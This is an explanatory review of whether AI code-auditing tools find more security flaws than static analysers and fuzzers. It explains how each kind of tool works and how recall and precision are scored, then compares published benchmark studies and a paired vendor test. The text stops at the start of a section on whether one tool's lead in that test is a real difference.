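# Do AI code-auditing tools find more security flaws than static analysers and fuzzers? The evidence so far and what would settle the question

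## How static analysers, fuzzers and AI auditors find flaws, and how they are scored

A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use to steal data or take control of a machine. Large programs run to millions of lines, too many for anyone to read carefully, so developers have long used other programs to help find flaws. Static analysers check source code against rules without running it. Companies often sell them as static application security testing (SAST) tools. Fuzzers run the software on huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes or other failures. More recent tools, called AI auditors, use a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) to read code and report suspected flaws.

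Each suspected flaw that a tool reports is a finding. A person or another program must then separate the real flaws from the false alarms, which security teams call triage. Once a real flaw becomes public, it normally receives a CVE, an identifier in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, and many comparisons of tools rely on lists of such known flaws.

Static analysers, fuzzers and AI auditors search for flaws in different ways and miss different ones. Comparing them therefore takes more than counting what each one finds, and two people scoring the same output in good faith can disagree about which tool did best.

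### Static analysers

A static analyser starts out much as a compiler does. GitHub's introduction to its CodeQL analyser, *CodeQL zero to hero part 1*, uses the example of a web page that takes a username from a visitor's request, inserts it into a database command and runs the command. A visitor who sends a fragment of database language instead of a name can change what the command does. This is called SQL injection, after the language the commands are written in.

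The analyser first splits the program's text into tokens (names, operators, strings) and drops the comments. It parses the tokens into a syntax tree, whose nodes have types that distinguish a call to the database function from a variable with a similar name. It uses the tree to derive a control-flow graph, which records the order in which statements can run, and a data-flow graph. GitHub's *About data flow analysis* explains that the nodes of the data-flow graph are the program elements that carry a value at run time, and that an edge joins two of them when a value can move from one to the other.

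To find an injection flaw, the analyser searches the graph for a path from a source, where outside data enters the program, to a sink, which is a dangerous operation. A rule names the sources and sinks. Plain data-flow analysis misses the path in the username example, because pasting the name into a command produces a new string with a different value. Taint tracking adds edges for such steps, so if x came from outside and the program computes y = x + 1, then y counts as tainted too. The analyser reports a path as a finding unless it passes through a function that makes the data harmless.

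According to GitHub's *About CodeQL*, CodeQL turns code into a database, runs queries against it, and presents the matches as warnings with a location or a path. The queries contain human knowledge about flaws. Most analysers are less flexible than CodeQL. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) reviewed 246 analysers from the research literature up to the end of 2024, and 240 papers described checks that sit in the analyser's own code, where a user can't easily change or extend them. Data-flow analysis was the most common technique, used by 169 of the analysers.

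A static analyser reports only the flaws that its rules describe. Hurlin (2025), in *Getting started with CodeQL, GitHub's declarative static analyzer for security*, shows this with a program of about a dozen lines that passes text from a web request to sarge, a little-used Python library that runs system commands. Any visitor can therefore run commands on the server. CodeQL's standard queries returned only a warning about an unused variable. CodeQL does not inspect the source code of a program's dependencies, so someone has to write rules for each library, and nobody had done so for sarge. After Hurlin wrote a short rule that marked the library's run function as a sink, CodeQL reported the whole path from the web request to that function.

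GitHub lists further obstacles: some library code is unavailable, some behaviour is determined only when the program runs, and two pointers can refer to the same memory, so a write through one changes the value read through the other. There is also a theoretical limit. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites the halting problem and Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can decide such properties of a program's behaviour for every possible program. Every analyser therefore approximates, which produces both false alarms and misses. For example, Hermann and colleagues describe an analyser that treats a whole array as tainted once a single tainted value has gone into it.

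### Fuzzers

A fuzzer needs no rules about flaws. The user writes a fuzz target, a small function that accepts any sequence of bytes and feeds it to the software under test. The manual for LLVM's *libFuzzer*, which comes with the Clang compiler, describes the loop that follows. The fuzzer starts with a corpus of sample inputs (for an image library, a few small pictures), changes one at random, and runs the target on the result. The compiler has inserted counters that record which parts of the code ran. If the changed input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer adds it to the corpus and mutates it in turn.

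The manual's toy program shows why this feedback matters. It fails only on an input that begins with "HI!". Blind guessing would usually take millions of tries, because there are about 16.8 million possible three-byte strings. With feedback, the fuzzer adds an input that begins with "H" to its corpus because it reaches a new branch, then does the same with one that begins with "HI". In the sample log, the failure comes soon after input 1,832.

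A crash is the clearest sign of a flaw. But a program that reads one byte past the end of a buffer often keeps running, so developers usually build the software with sanitizers, extra checks that stop the program at the moment of the error. The fuzzer then saves the input that caused the failure. Because anyone can run that input again, false alarms are much less of a problem than with static analysers, although time-outs often turn out to be harmless.

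Fuzzing has two obvious gaps. The first is flaws that don't make the program fail. An online shop that shows one customer another customer's invoice keeps running normally, so a fuzzer records no failure unless somebody has written a check for that mistake. The second is flaws in code that no fuzz target reaches. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes GStreamer, a media framework in OSS-Fuzz, the service that continuously fuzzes more than 1,300 open-source projects. In December 2024 a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer after it had been fuzzed for seven years. It had two active fuzz targets, which covered about 19% of its code, while the encryption library OpenSSL had 139 targets. The PDF library Poppler had 16 targets and about 60% coverage, but the document viewer built on it also ships with a library for another file format, which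 was not in the fuzzing build and contained a critical flaw.

A fuzzer can also miss flaws in code it covers. In another of GitHub's examples, a fuzzer ran one function 1,910 times without a failure, although the function divides by zero if one field holds exactly 4,312. Other flaws need larger inputs or more time than fuzzers usually allow. One in the library libxml2 needs an input of more than 2 gigabytes, while the fuzzer AFL caps inputs at 1 megabyte. One in Poppler took 12 hours to trigger, while fuzzers typically allow each input a few milliseconds.

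### AI auditors

In an AI auditor, a language model receives source code as text, together with instructions, and lists suspected flaws. The instructions, tools and pipeline around the model make up the harness, which determines what the model sees and what it reports. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers, describes the usual arrangement as a loop. The model receives the current state (some code, or the output of a tool) and chooses an action. The harness carries out the action and returns the result, which the model reasons about before choosing again.

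In an audit of a library that opens files, for example, the model might read a function that copies a block of data and flag that the copy may rely on a length stated in the file. It then retrieves the functions that call this one to check whether any of them tests the length first. If none does, it may write a test and run the library on it with a sanitizer switched on. An error during the run confirms the flaw. Many harnesses also store notes outside the model's working text so that the model doesn't return to guesses that have already failed.

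Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security research team, described an early harness of this sort, Naptime, which gave the model a code browser and other tools modelled on a human researcher's workflow and checked its output automatically. Naptime became Big Sleep, a joint project with Google DeepMind, and in October 2024 Google Project Zero (2024) announced that Big Sleep had found its first real-world flaw, a memory error in the SQLite database engine. The model in such a harness does not seem to need special training for the job. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview, made by the AI company Anthropic, as a general-purpose model that is strikingly good at security tasks.

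Some AI auditors only read code and report suspected flaws without testing them, and some products pair the model with a static analyser. Nie and colleagues complain that researchers use the word "agent" for anything from one model with a few tools to a team of models with planners and critics, and that their assessments are often not comparable. A statement like "this model finds 60% of flaws" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the configuration, meaning the exact combination of tool, version, harness, model and settings.

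The design of an AI auditor doesn't exclude any kind of flaw, which is its main attraction, so it can notice the misdirected invoice. But it can miss a flaw if the model misreads what a function does or never receives the file that matters. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026), a guide for open-source maintainers, stresses how much the results depend on the prompt and the context supplied with it. The model can also be right by luck. Hermann and colleagues cite evidence that language models sometimes label code as vulnerable when the code they received contains too little to justify the verdict.

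An AI auditor's findings can also vary by chance from run to run. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026) warns developers that a single run will probably miss things that later runs would find. Suppose a configuration has a 30% chance of finding a certain flaw on each run, and that runs are independent. The chance of finding it at least once is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, over five runs and 97% over ten. False alarms also accumulate over those runs. A static analyser with the same rules and code should give the same list each time. Fuzzers mutate inputs at random, so their results vary too, which is why careful fuzzing experiments include repeated trials.

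OpenSSF advises developers to have AI auditors propose findings in one step and confirm them in another, because an agent that does both at once often dismisses real flaws. Two auditors built on the same model can therefore get quite different results just because they divide the work differently.

### Recall, precision and the reference set

Researchers score a tool by checking its findings against a reference set, a list of known flaws. Recall is the share of the reference set that the tool found. Precision is the share of the tool's findings that are real flaws.

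Suppose a program has 100 flaws, all of them known. Tool A reports 50 findings, of which 40 are real. Tool B reports 300, of which 60 are real. No two real findings describe the same flaw.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 50 | 300 |
| Real flaws found | 40 | 60 |
| False alarms | 10 | 240 |
| Recall | 40% | 60% |
| Precision | 80% | 20% |
| Findings to check per real flaw | 1.25 | 5 |

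B found 50% more flaws than A, but if triage takes 15 minutes a finding, B's list takes 75 hours to check and A's takes 12.5. A volunteer with 12.5 hours to spare gets 40 real flaws from A, and about 10 from B if B's list comes in no useful order. A bank with 75 hours of staff time available may well prefer B, since missed flaws cost it more than the staff time. Researchers often combine precision and recall into an F-score, their harmonic mean, which here is 0.53 for A and 0.30 for B. The higher score makes A the better tool only if one accepts the F-score's weighting, which doesn't account for what a missed flaw costs.

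The totals also don't show how many flaws both tools found. Running both tools finds 60 flaws if all of A's 40 are among B's 60, and 100 if the two lists don't overlap. Distinguishing these cases requires a paired comparison, in which both tools run on the same code and are scored on each flaw. The informative flaws are the discordant ones, which one tool found and the other missed.

In real software, nobody has a complete list of the flaws. Suppose the reference set lists a random half of the 100. About 20 of A's 40 real findings will match it, and the scorer will count the other 20 as false alarms, so A's measured precision will be 20 out of 50, or 40%, instead of 80%. B's will drop from 20% to 10%. When the reference set is incomplete, measured precision is only a lower bound, and the true figure could be slightly or much higher. Correcting it requires examining every unmatched finding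 by hand, which for B means 270 findings.

Recall has even less of a guarantee. If the list held a random half of the flaws, both tools would keep roughly their true recall. But lists tend to hold flaws that somebody has already found by some method. If the 50 listed flaws included all 40 of A's and only 20 of B's, A would score 80% and B 40%, and the ranking would be reversed.

A scorer must also decide what counts as a match. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers*, by Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, gives an example from libxml2. One line adds up the size of a piece of text, and the sum can overflow, so the program later reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it. None of the six analysers tested flagged that line. Three of them flagged lines further down, where the damage may appear, and some of those warnings were about a failure to release memory.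 A rule that accepts any warning in the right function counts these warnings as a success. A root-cause match, which credits a finding only if it explains why the code is unsafe, would probably reject them, since a developer who went looking for unreleased memory might never notice the sum.

Loose matching also invalidates the lower bound, because a false alarm in the right place can count as a real finding. It can change how the tools rank, too. Lipp and colleagues describe an earlier study that counted a flaw as found if the tool flagged the right file, and in which Cppcheck scored 83.5% and Flawfinder 36.2%. In their own test, which matched findings by function, Flawfinder scored well above Cppcheck. The two studies used different code, so the matching rule may not fully explain the change.

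### The record of the older tools

The 2022 study by Lipp and colleagues is the fullest of the peer-reviewed measurements to draw on here. They ran five free analysers and one commercial product, whose name they withheld, on 27 programs with 192 known flaws, all from real software. They switched on every relevant check. Then they scored the output under four rules, which differ in whether a tool must flag one affected function or all of them, and in whether it must also name the right class of flaw. These were the results for the best single tool (the commercial one each time) and the best combination of tools:

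| What counts as finding a flaw | Best tool missed | Best combination missed |
|---|---|---|
| One affected function flagged, for any reason | 47% | 30% |
| One affected function flagged, with the right class of flaw | 70% | 57% |
| All affected functions flagged, for any reason | 64% | 43% |
| All affected functions flagged, with the right class of flaw | 80% | 69% |

The same tool on the same code has a recall of 53% or 20%, depending on the scoring rule. Combining tools found 21 to 34 more flaws, a gain of 11 to 17 percentage points. (The paper's conclusion gives the gain as 21 to 34 percentage points, which seems to be a mistake, since those are the counts.) Combining tools also raised the share of functions flagged by about 15 percentage points. The programs contain 55,203 functions, so that is about 8,000 more to review.

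Lipp and colleagues did not report precision, because the programs may contain undiscovered flaws. They used the share of flagged functions as a stand-in, which is reasonable when only 223 functions, about 0.4%, contained a known flaw. CodeQL produced no result on the Binutils programs after more than two weeks of running, and the researchers scored it at zero there. Binutils contains 59 of the 192 flaws, so CodeQL could not have scored above 69% overall. The tool versions date from 2018 to 2020 where the paper gives a date, and current ones may do better.

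Older studies had reported higher detection rates, many of them around 80%, mostly because they used artificial flaws, which are easier to spot. Infer, an analyser from Meta, found 79% of the flaws in one such test. On real code, the results were similar to those of Lipp and colleagues or worse. They cite a study in which three Java analysers missed 95.5% of 597 real bugs, not all of them security flaws.

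Few other papers measure how accurate their tools are. Hermann and colleagues reviewed 246 papers and found that 43 reported precision and 39 reported recall. They attribute these low numbers to the lack of complete reference sets. Most papers showed only that the tool finds something, and 11.8% claimed to have found flaws that an attacker could exploit.

The older evidence on fuzzers consists largely of bug counts. In *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, Ding and Le Goues analysed 23,907 bugs that OSS-Fuzz had found in 316 projects, and judged the service often effective at finding bugs quickly. Their count doesn't measure recall, because nobody knows how many bugs the projects contained. It may also include many bugs that are not security flaws.

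The older tools are therefore an imperfect baseline for AI auditors. An AI auditor can beat the best static analyser in the 2022 study and still miss a third of the known flaws. The older tools' results also depend on the effort put into setting them up. On Hurlin's example, CodeQL's recall was 0% with the standard queries and 100% after one short rule was added, and a fuzzer with two fuzz targets is a very different baseline from one with 139. Selection probably also biases the comparison against static analysers. Lipp and colleagues cite a survey in which 77% of open-source projects used at least one static analyser. Where developers fixed what the analyser reported, the flaws that reached a release and later received a CVE are partly the ones it had missed, so a reference set made of CVEs leaves out some of the flaws it caught.

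## Academic tests of AI models against static analysers on known flaws

Since 2024, researchers have run AI models and static analysers on the same code and scored both against a list of known flaws. The AI models found a larger share of the flaws in four of six such studies, and a static analyser did in the other two. Recall, the share of known flaws found, ranges from 0% to 44% for CodeQL and from 0% to 100% for the AI models. Much of that spread comes from the design of the tests. Some comes from the age of the models, which lag those of late 2026 by nine months to two and a half years.

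### One function at a time

Zhou, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Static Application Security Testing Tools and Large Language Models*, compared 15 static analysers with 12 open models on Java, C and Python projects. Their results are now out of date. They used models of at most 8 billion parameters because their hardware could not handle larger ones, and left out GPT-4 because running it over 5.5 million functions would have cost too much. Some of the models could read only 512 tokens (word fragments) at once, so the researchers split every project into single functions and had the models assess each one separately.

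The reference set held 270 CVEs, but most were used to train the models, leaving only a tenth for the test. The reported recalls are all multiples of 12.5% for Java, 11.1% for C and 10% for Python, which implies that the test included 8 Java, 9 C and 10 Python flaws. Finding one more flaw by chance would therefore raise recall for that language by at least 10 percentage points.

A tool counted as finding a flaw if it flagged at least one function that the fix changed. On the Java projects, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that the researchers had trained further for this task found all eight flaws, while the best analyser, Horusec, found three. But Llama 3 flagged 21.8% of all functions and Horusec 1.7%. The average project has about 46,000 functions, so a reviewer would read roughly 10,000 functions for each flaw that Llama 3 found and 2,100 for each that Horusec found. In one set-up, another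 model, StarCoder2, flagged 77.4% of the Java functions but found only five of the eight flaws. Flagging functions at random at that rate would find at least six on average.

On the C projects, CodeQL and a version of the model CodeLlama each found four of nine flaws, and CodeQL flagged slightly fewer functions. Zhou and colleagues concluded that combining models works best for Java, while combining analysers works best for C and Python. The test included 27 flaws, so that difference between languages could easily be due to chance.

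Any model that sees only one function at a time is at a disadvantage, because whether a memory copy can overflow often depends on a check in the calling function. *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories* (Yildiz, 2025) tested models and agents on a benchmark of 879 CVEs. Agents that could read code from other functions separated vulnerable from safe code better than models that could not, though both were inconsistent.

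### Programs written to be vulnerable

A model can read a whole program at once if the program is tiny. Gnieciak and Szandala (2025), in *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools*, prepared ten C# projects with 63 flaws, among them SQL injection, hard-coded passwords and outdated libraries. The largest project has 5,317 characters, and all ten together have about 42,000. They put each project into a single prompt for GPT-4.1, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3, and ran SonarQube, CodeQL and Snyk Code with default settings. Their per-project counts add up as follows:

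| | Findings | Real flaws found (of 63) | Recall | Precision | F-score, average of ten projects | F-score, all flaws pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74 | 55 | 87% | 74% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70 | 52 | 83% | 74% | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Mistral Large | 61 | 48 | 76% | 79% | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Snyk Code | 57 | 42 | 67% | 74% | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| CodeQL | 26 | 21 | 33% | 81% | 0.39 | 0.47 |
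| SonarQube | 15 | 13 | 21% | 87% | 0.26 | 0.33 |

The published scores are averages across projects, which favours the models. A project with one flaw counts as much as a project with 13, and a tool that reports nothing on a project gets a precision of zero there. Pooling the flaws from all projects cuts the gap between Snyk Code and the weakest model from 0.20 to 0.07. The models still score higher than Snyk Code, and clearly higher than CodeQL and SonarQube.

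Gnieciak and Szandala also made an allowance for the models by ignoring line numbers when scoring them, because the models always named the right file but never the right lines. This hardly matters for files averaging about 740 characters, which a developer can read in a minute. The models wrongly reported the latest versions of some libraries as outdated, presumably because those versions came out after their training data ended.

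Santas Ciavatta, Bermejo Higuera and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of Large Language Models (LLMs) and Static Analysis*, reached what looks like the opposite result, that static analysis is best for business-critical software. They compared the static analyser FindSecBugs with six small models that fit on an ordinary computer and two Google models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used the OWASP Benchmark, a public set of 2,740 synthetic Java test cases, some vulnerable and some safe.

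The researchers call a setting "business-critical" if only recall counts, because the owner has the staff to check every false alarm. FindSecBugs had the highest recall overall, but this is weak evidence of skill, since a tool that flagged every test case would have a recall of 100%. Gemini 2.0 Flash with FindSecBugs' findings in its input did best on measures that also penalise false alarms. Results also differed by type of flaw. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the highest recall on command injection, while FindSecBugs scored best on every measure for weak random numbers. FindSecBugs also had an advantage as the baseline, because the researchers chose it for scoring best among several open-source analysers on this same benchmark.

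The largest test of this kind comes from a company that sells one of the contestants. Pellew and Raza (2026), in *RealVuln*, work for Kolega.Dev, whose own AI auditor ranks first on their preferred measure. They collected 26 Python web applications that their makers built with flaws on purpose, for teaching or for hacking competitions. The code runs to about 20,000 lines, in which Pellew and Raza labelled 676 flaws and 120 traps, meaning code that looks dangerous and is safe. They ran 15 tools, all with default settings, and gave the ten general-purpose models one shared prompt and the ability to search files and run commands. These are some of the results:

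| | Recall | Precision | F1 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolega.Dev | 80.9% | 38.8% | 52.4 | 73.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8% | 78.5% | 60.9 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.1% | 77.4% | 60.1 | 51.0 |
| Grok 3 (lowest-scoring general model) | 19.7% | 83.7% | 31.9 | 21.3 |
| Semgrep | 17.5% | 20.5% | 18.9 | 17.7 |
| Snyk Code | 16.7% | 28.2% | 21.0 | 17.4 |
| GitHub's SecLab agent with GPT-5.4 | 7.7% | 60.5% | 13.7 | 8.4 |
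| SonarQube | 6.5% | 61.1% | 11.8 | 7.1 |

F1 is the ordinary F-score. F3 weights recall nine times as heavily as precision. For precision P and recall R, it equals 10PR / (9P + R). Pellew and Raza justify using F3 by arguing that a missed flaw does far more harm than a false alarm, which is often true. Their product, Kolega.Dev, ranks first under F3 but sixth under F1, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads. They disclose the conflict of interest and have published the labels, raw output and scoring code, so anyone can re-rank the tools.

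The paper describes three tiers, with specialised AI tools above general models and general models above static analysers. The results don't support the top tier, because it contains only two tools and one of them, GitHub's agent, scores below the static analyser Semgrep. That agent picks three to five kinds of threat per application and ignores the rest. The gap between general models and static analysers is much better supported, since all ten general models beat all three analysers on both recall and precision.

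Some of that gap comes from the labels. Pellew and Raza count an application without a login check as flawed even if its developers left the check out by design, and rules that search for dangerous code have trouble detecting a missing check. But the models also did better on SQL injection, where analysers should be strong, with 95% recall against the analysers' 32%.

A finding counted as correct if it named the right file, an acceptable class of flaw and a line within ten lines of the labelled code. The line condition excludes little because the code contains so many flaws. If the permitted zones around the 676 flaws did not overlap, they would cover about 70% of all lines, so whether a finding counts as correct depends mostly on the class of flaw it names.

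### Whole projects

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested two general coding agents and four static analysers on 265 known flaws from real C, C++ and Java projects. The flaws fall into eight classes, such as memory leaks and command injection. The agents were OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, both without internet access. The static analysers used rules that the researchers chose by hand to fit the eight classes. The study counted a flaw as found only if the tool reported the vulnerable point in the program.

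| | C and C++ flaws found (of 110) | Java flaws found (of 155) | Recall | Findings in the affected files | Share matching a known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 65 | 127 | 72% | 626 | 31% |
| Codex | 66 | 99 | 62% | 355 | 46% |
| CodeQL | 15 | 22 | 14% | 1,352 | 3% |

The other analysers did no better. SpotBugs found 23 of the Java flaws, Semgrep found seven, and the Clang Static Analyzer found none of the C and C++ flaws. The analysers also found few flaws that the agents missed. CodeQL found at most three such flaws in any one class.

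This is the strongest evidence for AI auditors among the six studies, because the code is real and Li and colleagues took some care with the baseline. But the agents' instructions defined the class of flaw to look for, which someone auditing new code wouldn't know in advance. Li and colleagues also ran each AI configuration only once, so the scores include an unknown amount of luck.

In an extra experiment on the 50 memory leaks, CodeQL's results depended heavily on its set-up. A leak occurs when a program reserves memory and never releases it, and large projects often have their own functions for both steps. CodeQL found three of the leaks without a list of these functions and 28 when the researchers gave it one. The same list raised Codex from 34 to 45 and Claude Code from 40 to 48. So more than half of CodeQL's misses came from a lack of information that someone familiar with the project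 could supply, much as in Hurlin's example with the sarge library. Even so, CodeQL with the list found fewer leaks than either agent without it.

The agents had trouble with large files. In one case both missed a leak in a file of more than 17,000 lines because neither recognised the project's own function for reserving memory. The harness mattered at least as much as the model. RepoAudit, a specialised AI auditor that uses a fixed prompt to extract paths through the code and then parses the answers, found two of the 110 C and C++ flaws with GPT-5.4, while Codex found 66 with the same model.

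Li and colleagues also ran the tools on 24 current projects, or parts of projects, with no list of known flaws, to measure false alarms. Codex reported 44 findings, of which nine were false. Claude Code reported 131, of which 103 were false. About 85% of the sampled CodeQL findings were false. Codex itself judged which findings were real, an apparent conflict of interest, but the researchers checked 621 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 94%. They sampled up to five real and five false findings per tool and project, and Codex never reported more than six findings on a project, so the check should have covered nearly all of Codex's own findings.

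Of the two agents, Codex averaged $5.38 and 15 minutes per project, and Claude Code averaged $9.67 and 13 minutes. CodeQL averaged 21 minutes. Some specialised AI auditors cost far more, with one run of RepoAudit costing $1,248.

### An analyser as the answer key

Yohn, Flancher and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* that the models they tested can't replace these tools. They built a simple agent on three free models that run on a gaming laptop: Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The agent read the 224 Python files of three open-source programs, one file at a time. They compared its results with the 41 findings that Bandit, a static analyser for Python, had rated medium or high severity.

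The highest recall was 25%, or one of the four findings in the smallest program. In Fail2ban, which had the other 37 findings, no model's recall exceeded 3%. The third program had no such findings, so its reported recall of zero is meaningless.

Yohn and colleagues treated Bandit's findings as the complete and correct list of flaws, so Bandit's recall was 100% by construction and models got no credit for finding real flaws that Bandit missed. They name several candidates for such flaws, including a possible SQL injection in Fail2ban, but had no way to score them. Another analyser would have produced a different list. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) describes a test in which CodeQL, Bearer and Bandit gave AI-written code security scores of 0.99, 0.65 and 0.75.

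The evidence on false alarms is stronger, because people checked those findings against the source code. The models reported a standard way of loading settings during development as leaked passwords, and they often invented line numbers. The false-positive rate is less clear, because the paper's text gives 49% to 90% while its results table shows 14% to 89%, with Qwen 2.5 lowest on all three programs. The researchers concede that they never tuned the prompt and that relying on Bandit alone may be a weakness. The result probably holds for small free models with a simple harness, but it has little bearing on more capable ones.

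### Why the scores disagree

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was tested in two of the studies, with very different precision. In RealVuln, 78.5% of its findings were real flaws, compared with 21% on the current projects in Li and colleagues' study, where it ran inside Claude Code. The harness and instructions also differed, but the main reason is probably the density of flaws. RealVuln's teaching applications have one flaw for every 30 lines, so a suspicious-looking line is much more likely to be a flaw there than in a mature project. Precision measured on such applications is therefore a poor guide to the false alarms a maintainer would face.

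A model's recall may also fall when code contains many flaws. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 50% of the flaws in RealVuln and 72% in the older real projects. In *MultiVulnBench*, a controlled test on 20,000 files with zero to nine flaws each, models that were nearly perfect on files with one flaw missed far more of the flaws as the number per file rose.

The static analysers' scores are no more stable. With default settings, Snyk Code found 67% of the flaws in Gnieciak and Szandala's C# projects and 17% of those in RealVuln. The two tests used different programming languages and different definitions of a flaw. Neither score shows how Snyk Code would perform with rules adapted to the project. Most of the models also ran untuned, with one shared prompt, although an AI auditor often needs less adaptation to a new project.

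The models may also have seen the test flaws in training. RealVuln's applications are public, and some have published walkthroughs that explain the flaws. Pellew and Raza think some of this material was probably in the models' training data. They argue that memory wouldn't help a model avoid the 120 traps, but a model that remembered the full list of flaws could rule out the traps because they weren't on it. Li and colleagues used 265 flaws that are also public, most with patches. They found no sign of remembered CVE records in the agents' session logs, but a model can use memorised information without mentioning it. None of the six studies measured how much memorisation inflates recall. Static analysers have a milder form of the same advantage, since their makers may write rules with well-known flaws in mind.

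The last difference is the age of the models:

| Study | What the model read | What earned credit | Newest model tested | Model's age in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | One function | Right function | Phi-3, May 2024 | 31 months |
| Santas Ciavatta and colleagues | One short test case | Right verdict and class of flaw | Gemini 2.0 Flash, February 2025 | 22 months |
| Yohn and colleagues | One file | Match with Bandit, half credit for a partial match | Gemma 3, March 2025 | 21 months |
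| Gnieciak and Szandala | Whole small program | Right flaw in the right file | GPT-4.1, April 2025 | 20 months |
| Pellew and Raza | Whole small application, through tools | File, class of flaw and nearby line | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 9 months |
| Li and colleagues | Whole project, through tools | Vulnerable point in the program | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 9 months |

None of the six studies tested the strongest public models as of December 2026 (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4). Both studies in which a static analyser did better used models from early 2025 or before, most of them small enough to run on a single computer. Current models would probably score higher on the same code than any model in the table. Part of the improvement could be memory, because the published flaws are more likely to be in a newer model's training data.

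## A paired test of one static analyser and eight AI configurations

In October 2026 Snyk, which sells the Snyk Code analyser, published a test that avoids several weaknesses of the six academic studies. In *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran Snyk Code and eight AI configurations on the same 20 web applications and scored them against the same list of 108 flaws, a benchmark they call VulnBench 2.0. Snyk Code found 89 of the flaws, the best AI configuration found 85, and the two together found 101.

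Snyk Code found 82% of the flaws in this test. In earlier tests, it found 67% of the flaws in Gnieciak and Szandala's C# projects and 17% of those in Pellew and Raza's RealVuln. The new test's authors all work for Snyk, so it matters how they chose the flaws and what they counted as finding one.

### The flaws and the scoring rule

The applications are open-source programs in Go, JavaScript or TypeScript, Python and Java, ranging from about 480 to 60,000 lines. Each contains between 2 and 10 of the flaws. Some of these flaws already existed, because several of the applications are deliberately vulnerable demonstration programs. Tal and colleagues planted the rest with Cursor, an AI coding assistant, using models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They confirmed every flaw with a proof-of-concept attack and recorded the path an attacker's input takes from source to sink. In 62 of the 108 flaws, that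 path spans more than one file.

The largest class, with 19 flaws, is cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run code in another visitor's browser. Path traversal, which lets an attacker access files outside the intended folder, accounts for 16. Command injection and SQL injection account for 13 each.

A finding counts only if it names the right class of flaw and reports the right lines, give or take two. For 90 of the flaws, it must locate both the source and the sink. The other 18 have only one or two recorded locations, and one correct location is enough. Each finding can count for only one flaw. RealVuln, by comparison, accepted any line within ten lines of the labelled code. The paired test's rule isn't quite a root-cause match, because nobody scores the explanation, but a tool that correctly names the class, source and sink has identified most of the cause.

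Each run started in a fresh workspace containing only the application's code, and no tool received a hint about which flaws or classes of flaw to look for. In the study by Li and colleagues, by contrast, the agents' instructions defined the class.

The AI configurations are products that a security team could install, rather than bare models with a researcher's prompt. Three use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with its built-in /security-review command. They differ in the model (Claude Opus 5 or the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5) and in effort, the setting for how much the model reasons before answering. One of the three also had to call Snyk Code once and could use its findings. Three more use Codex Security, OpenAI's security scanner, with the models GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol. The last two use DeepSec, an AI scanner that works with models from either company.

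### Flaws found, findings reported and time taken

| Configuration | Flaws found (of 108) | Findings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk Code | 89 | 425 | 21% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5, xhigh effort | 85 | 114 | 75% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5, medium effort, with Snyk Code's findings | 80 | 97 | 82% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5, xhigh effort | 73 | 98 | 74% |
| Codex Security, GPT-5.6 Luna | 45 | 216 | 21% |
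| Codex Security, GPT-5.6 Terra | 35 | 221 | 16% |
| Codex Security, GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 | 267 | 13% |
| DeepSec, Opus 5 (easier rule) | 37 | 524 | 7% |
| DeepSec, GPT-5.6 Sol (easier rule) | 1 | 10 | 10% |

"Xhigh" was the highest effort setting in the test. DeepSec's output doesn't label sources and sinks, so Tal and colleagues gave it credit for any one correct line on the path. Its scores therefore can't be compared with the others.

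Snyk Code found four more flaws than Opus 5 but reported 425 findings to Opus 5's 114. Of the 425, 195 are passwords or keys in the source code, a class that the reference set leaves out. In the 14 classes that the benchmark scores, Snyk Code has 129 findings and Opus 5 has 105. Snyk Code's precision in those classes is 69% and Opus 5's is 81%, a gap of 12 percentage points, compared with 54 across all findings. Which gap is the fairer comparison depends on whether a team wants reports of passwords in its code. Gnieciak and Szandala counted them as flaws.

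The difference in speed doesn't depend on such choices. Snyk Code scanned all 20 applications in 8 minutes. The AI configurations in the main comparison took between 2.4 and 8.9 hours. Opus 5 at xhigh effort took about five and a half hours and cost roughly $165. Snyk Code has no model cost per scan, but it needs a licence, and the comparison doesn't include the cost of that.

More expensive models sometimes found more flaws. Opus 5 cost 4.2 times as much as Sonnet 5 and found 12 more, but GPT-5.6 Sol cost 35 times as much as GPT-5.6 Luna and found 11 fewer.

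### Whether 89 against 85 is a real difference

Because both tools ran on the same code, each of the 108 flaws falls into one of four groups:

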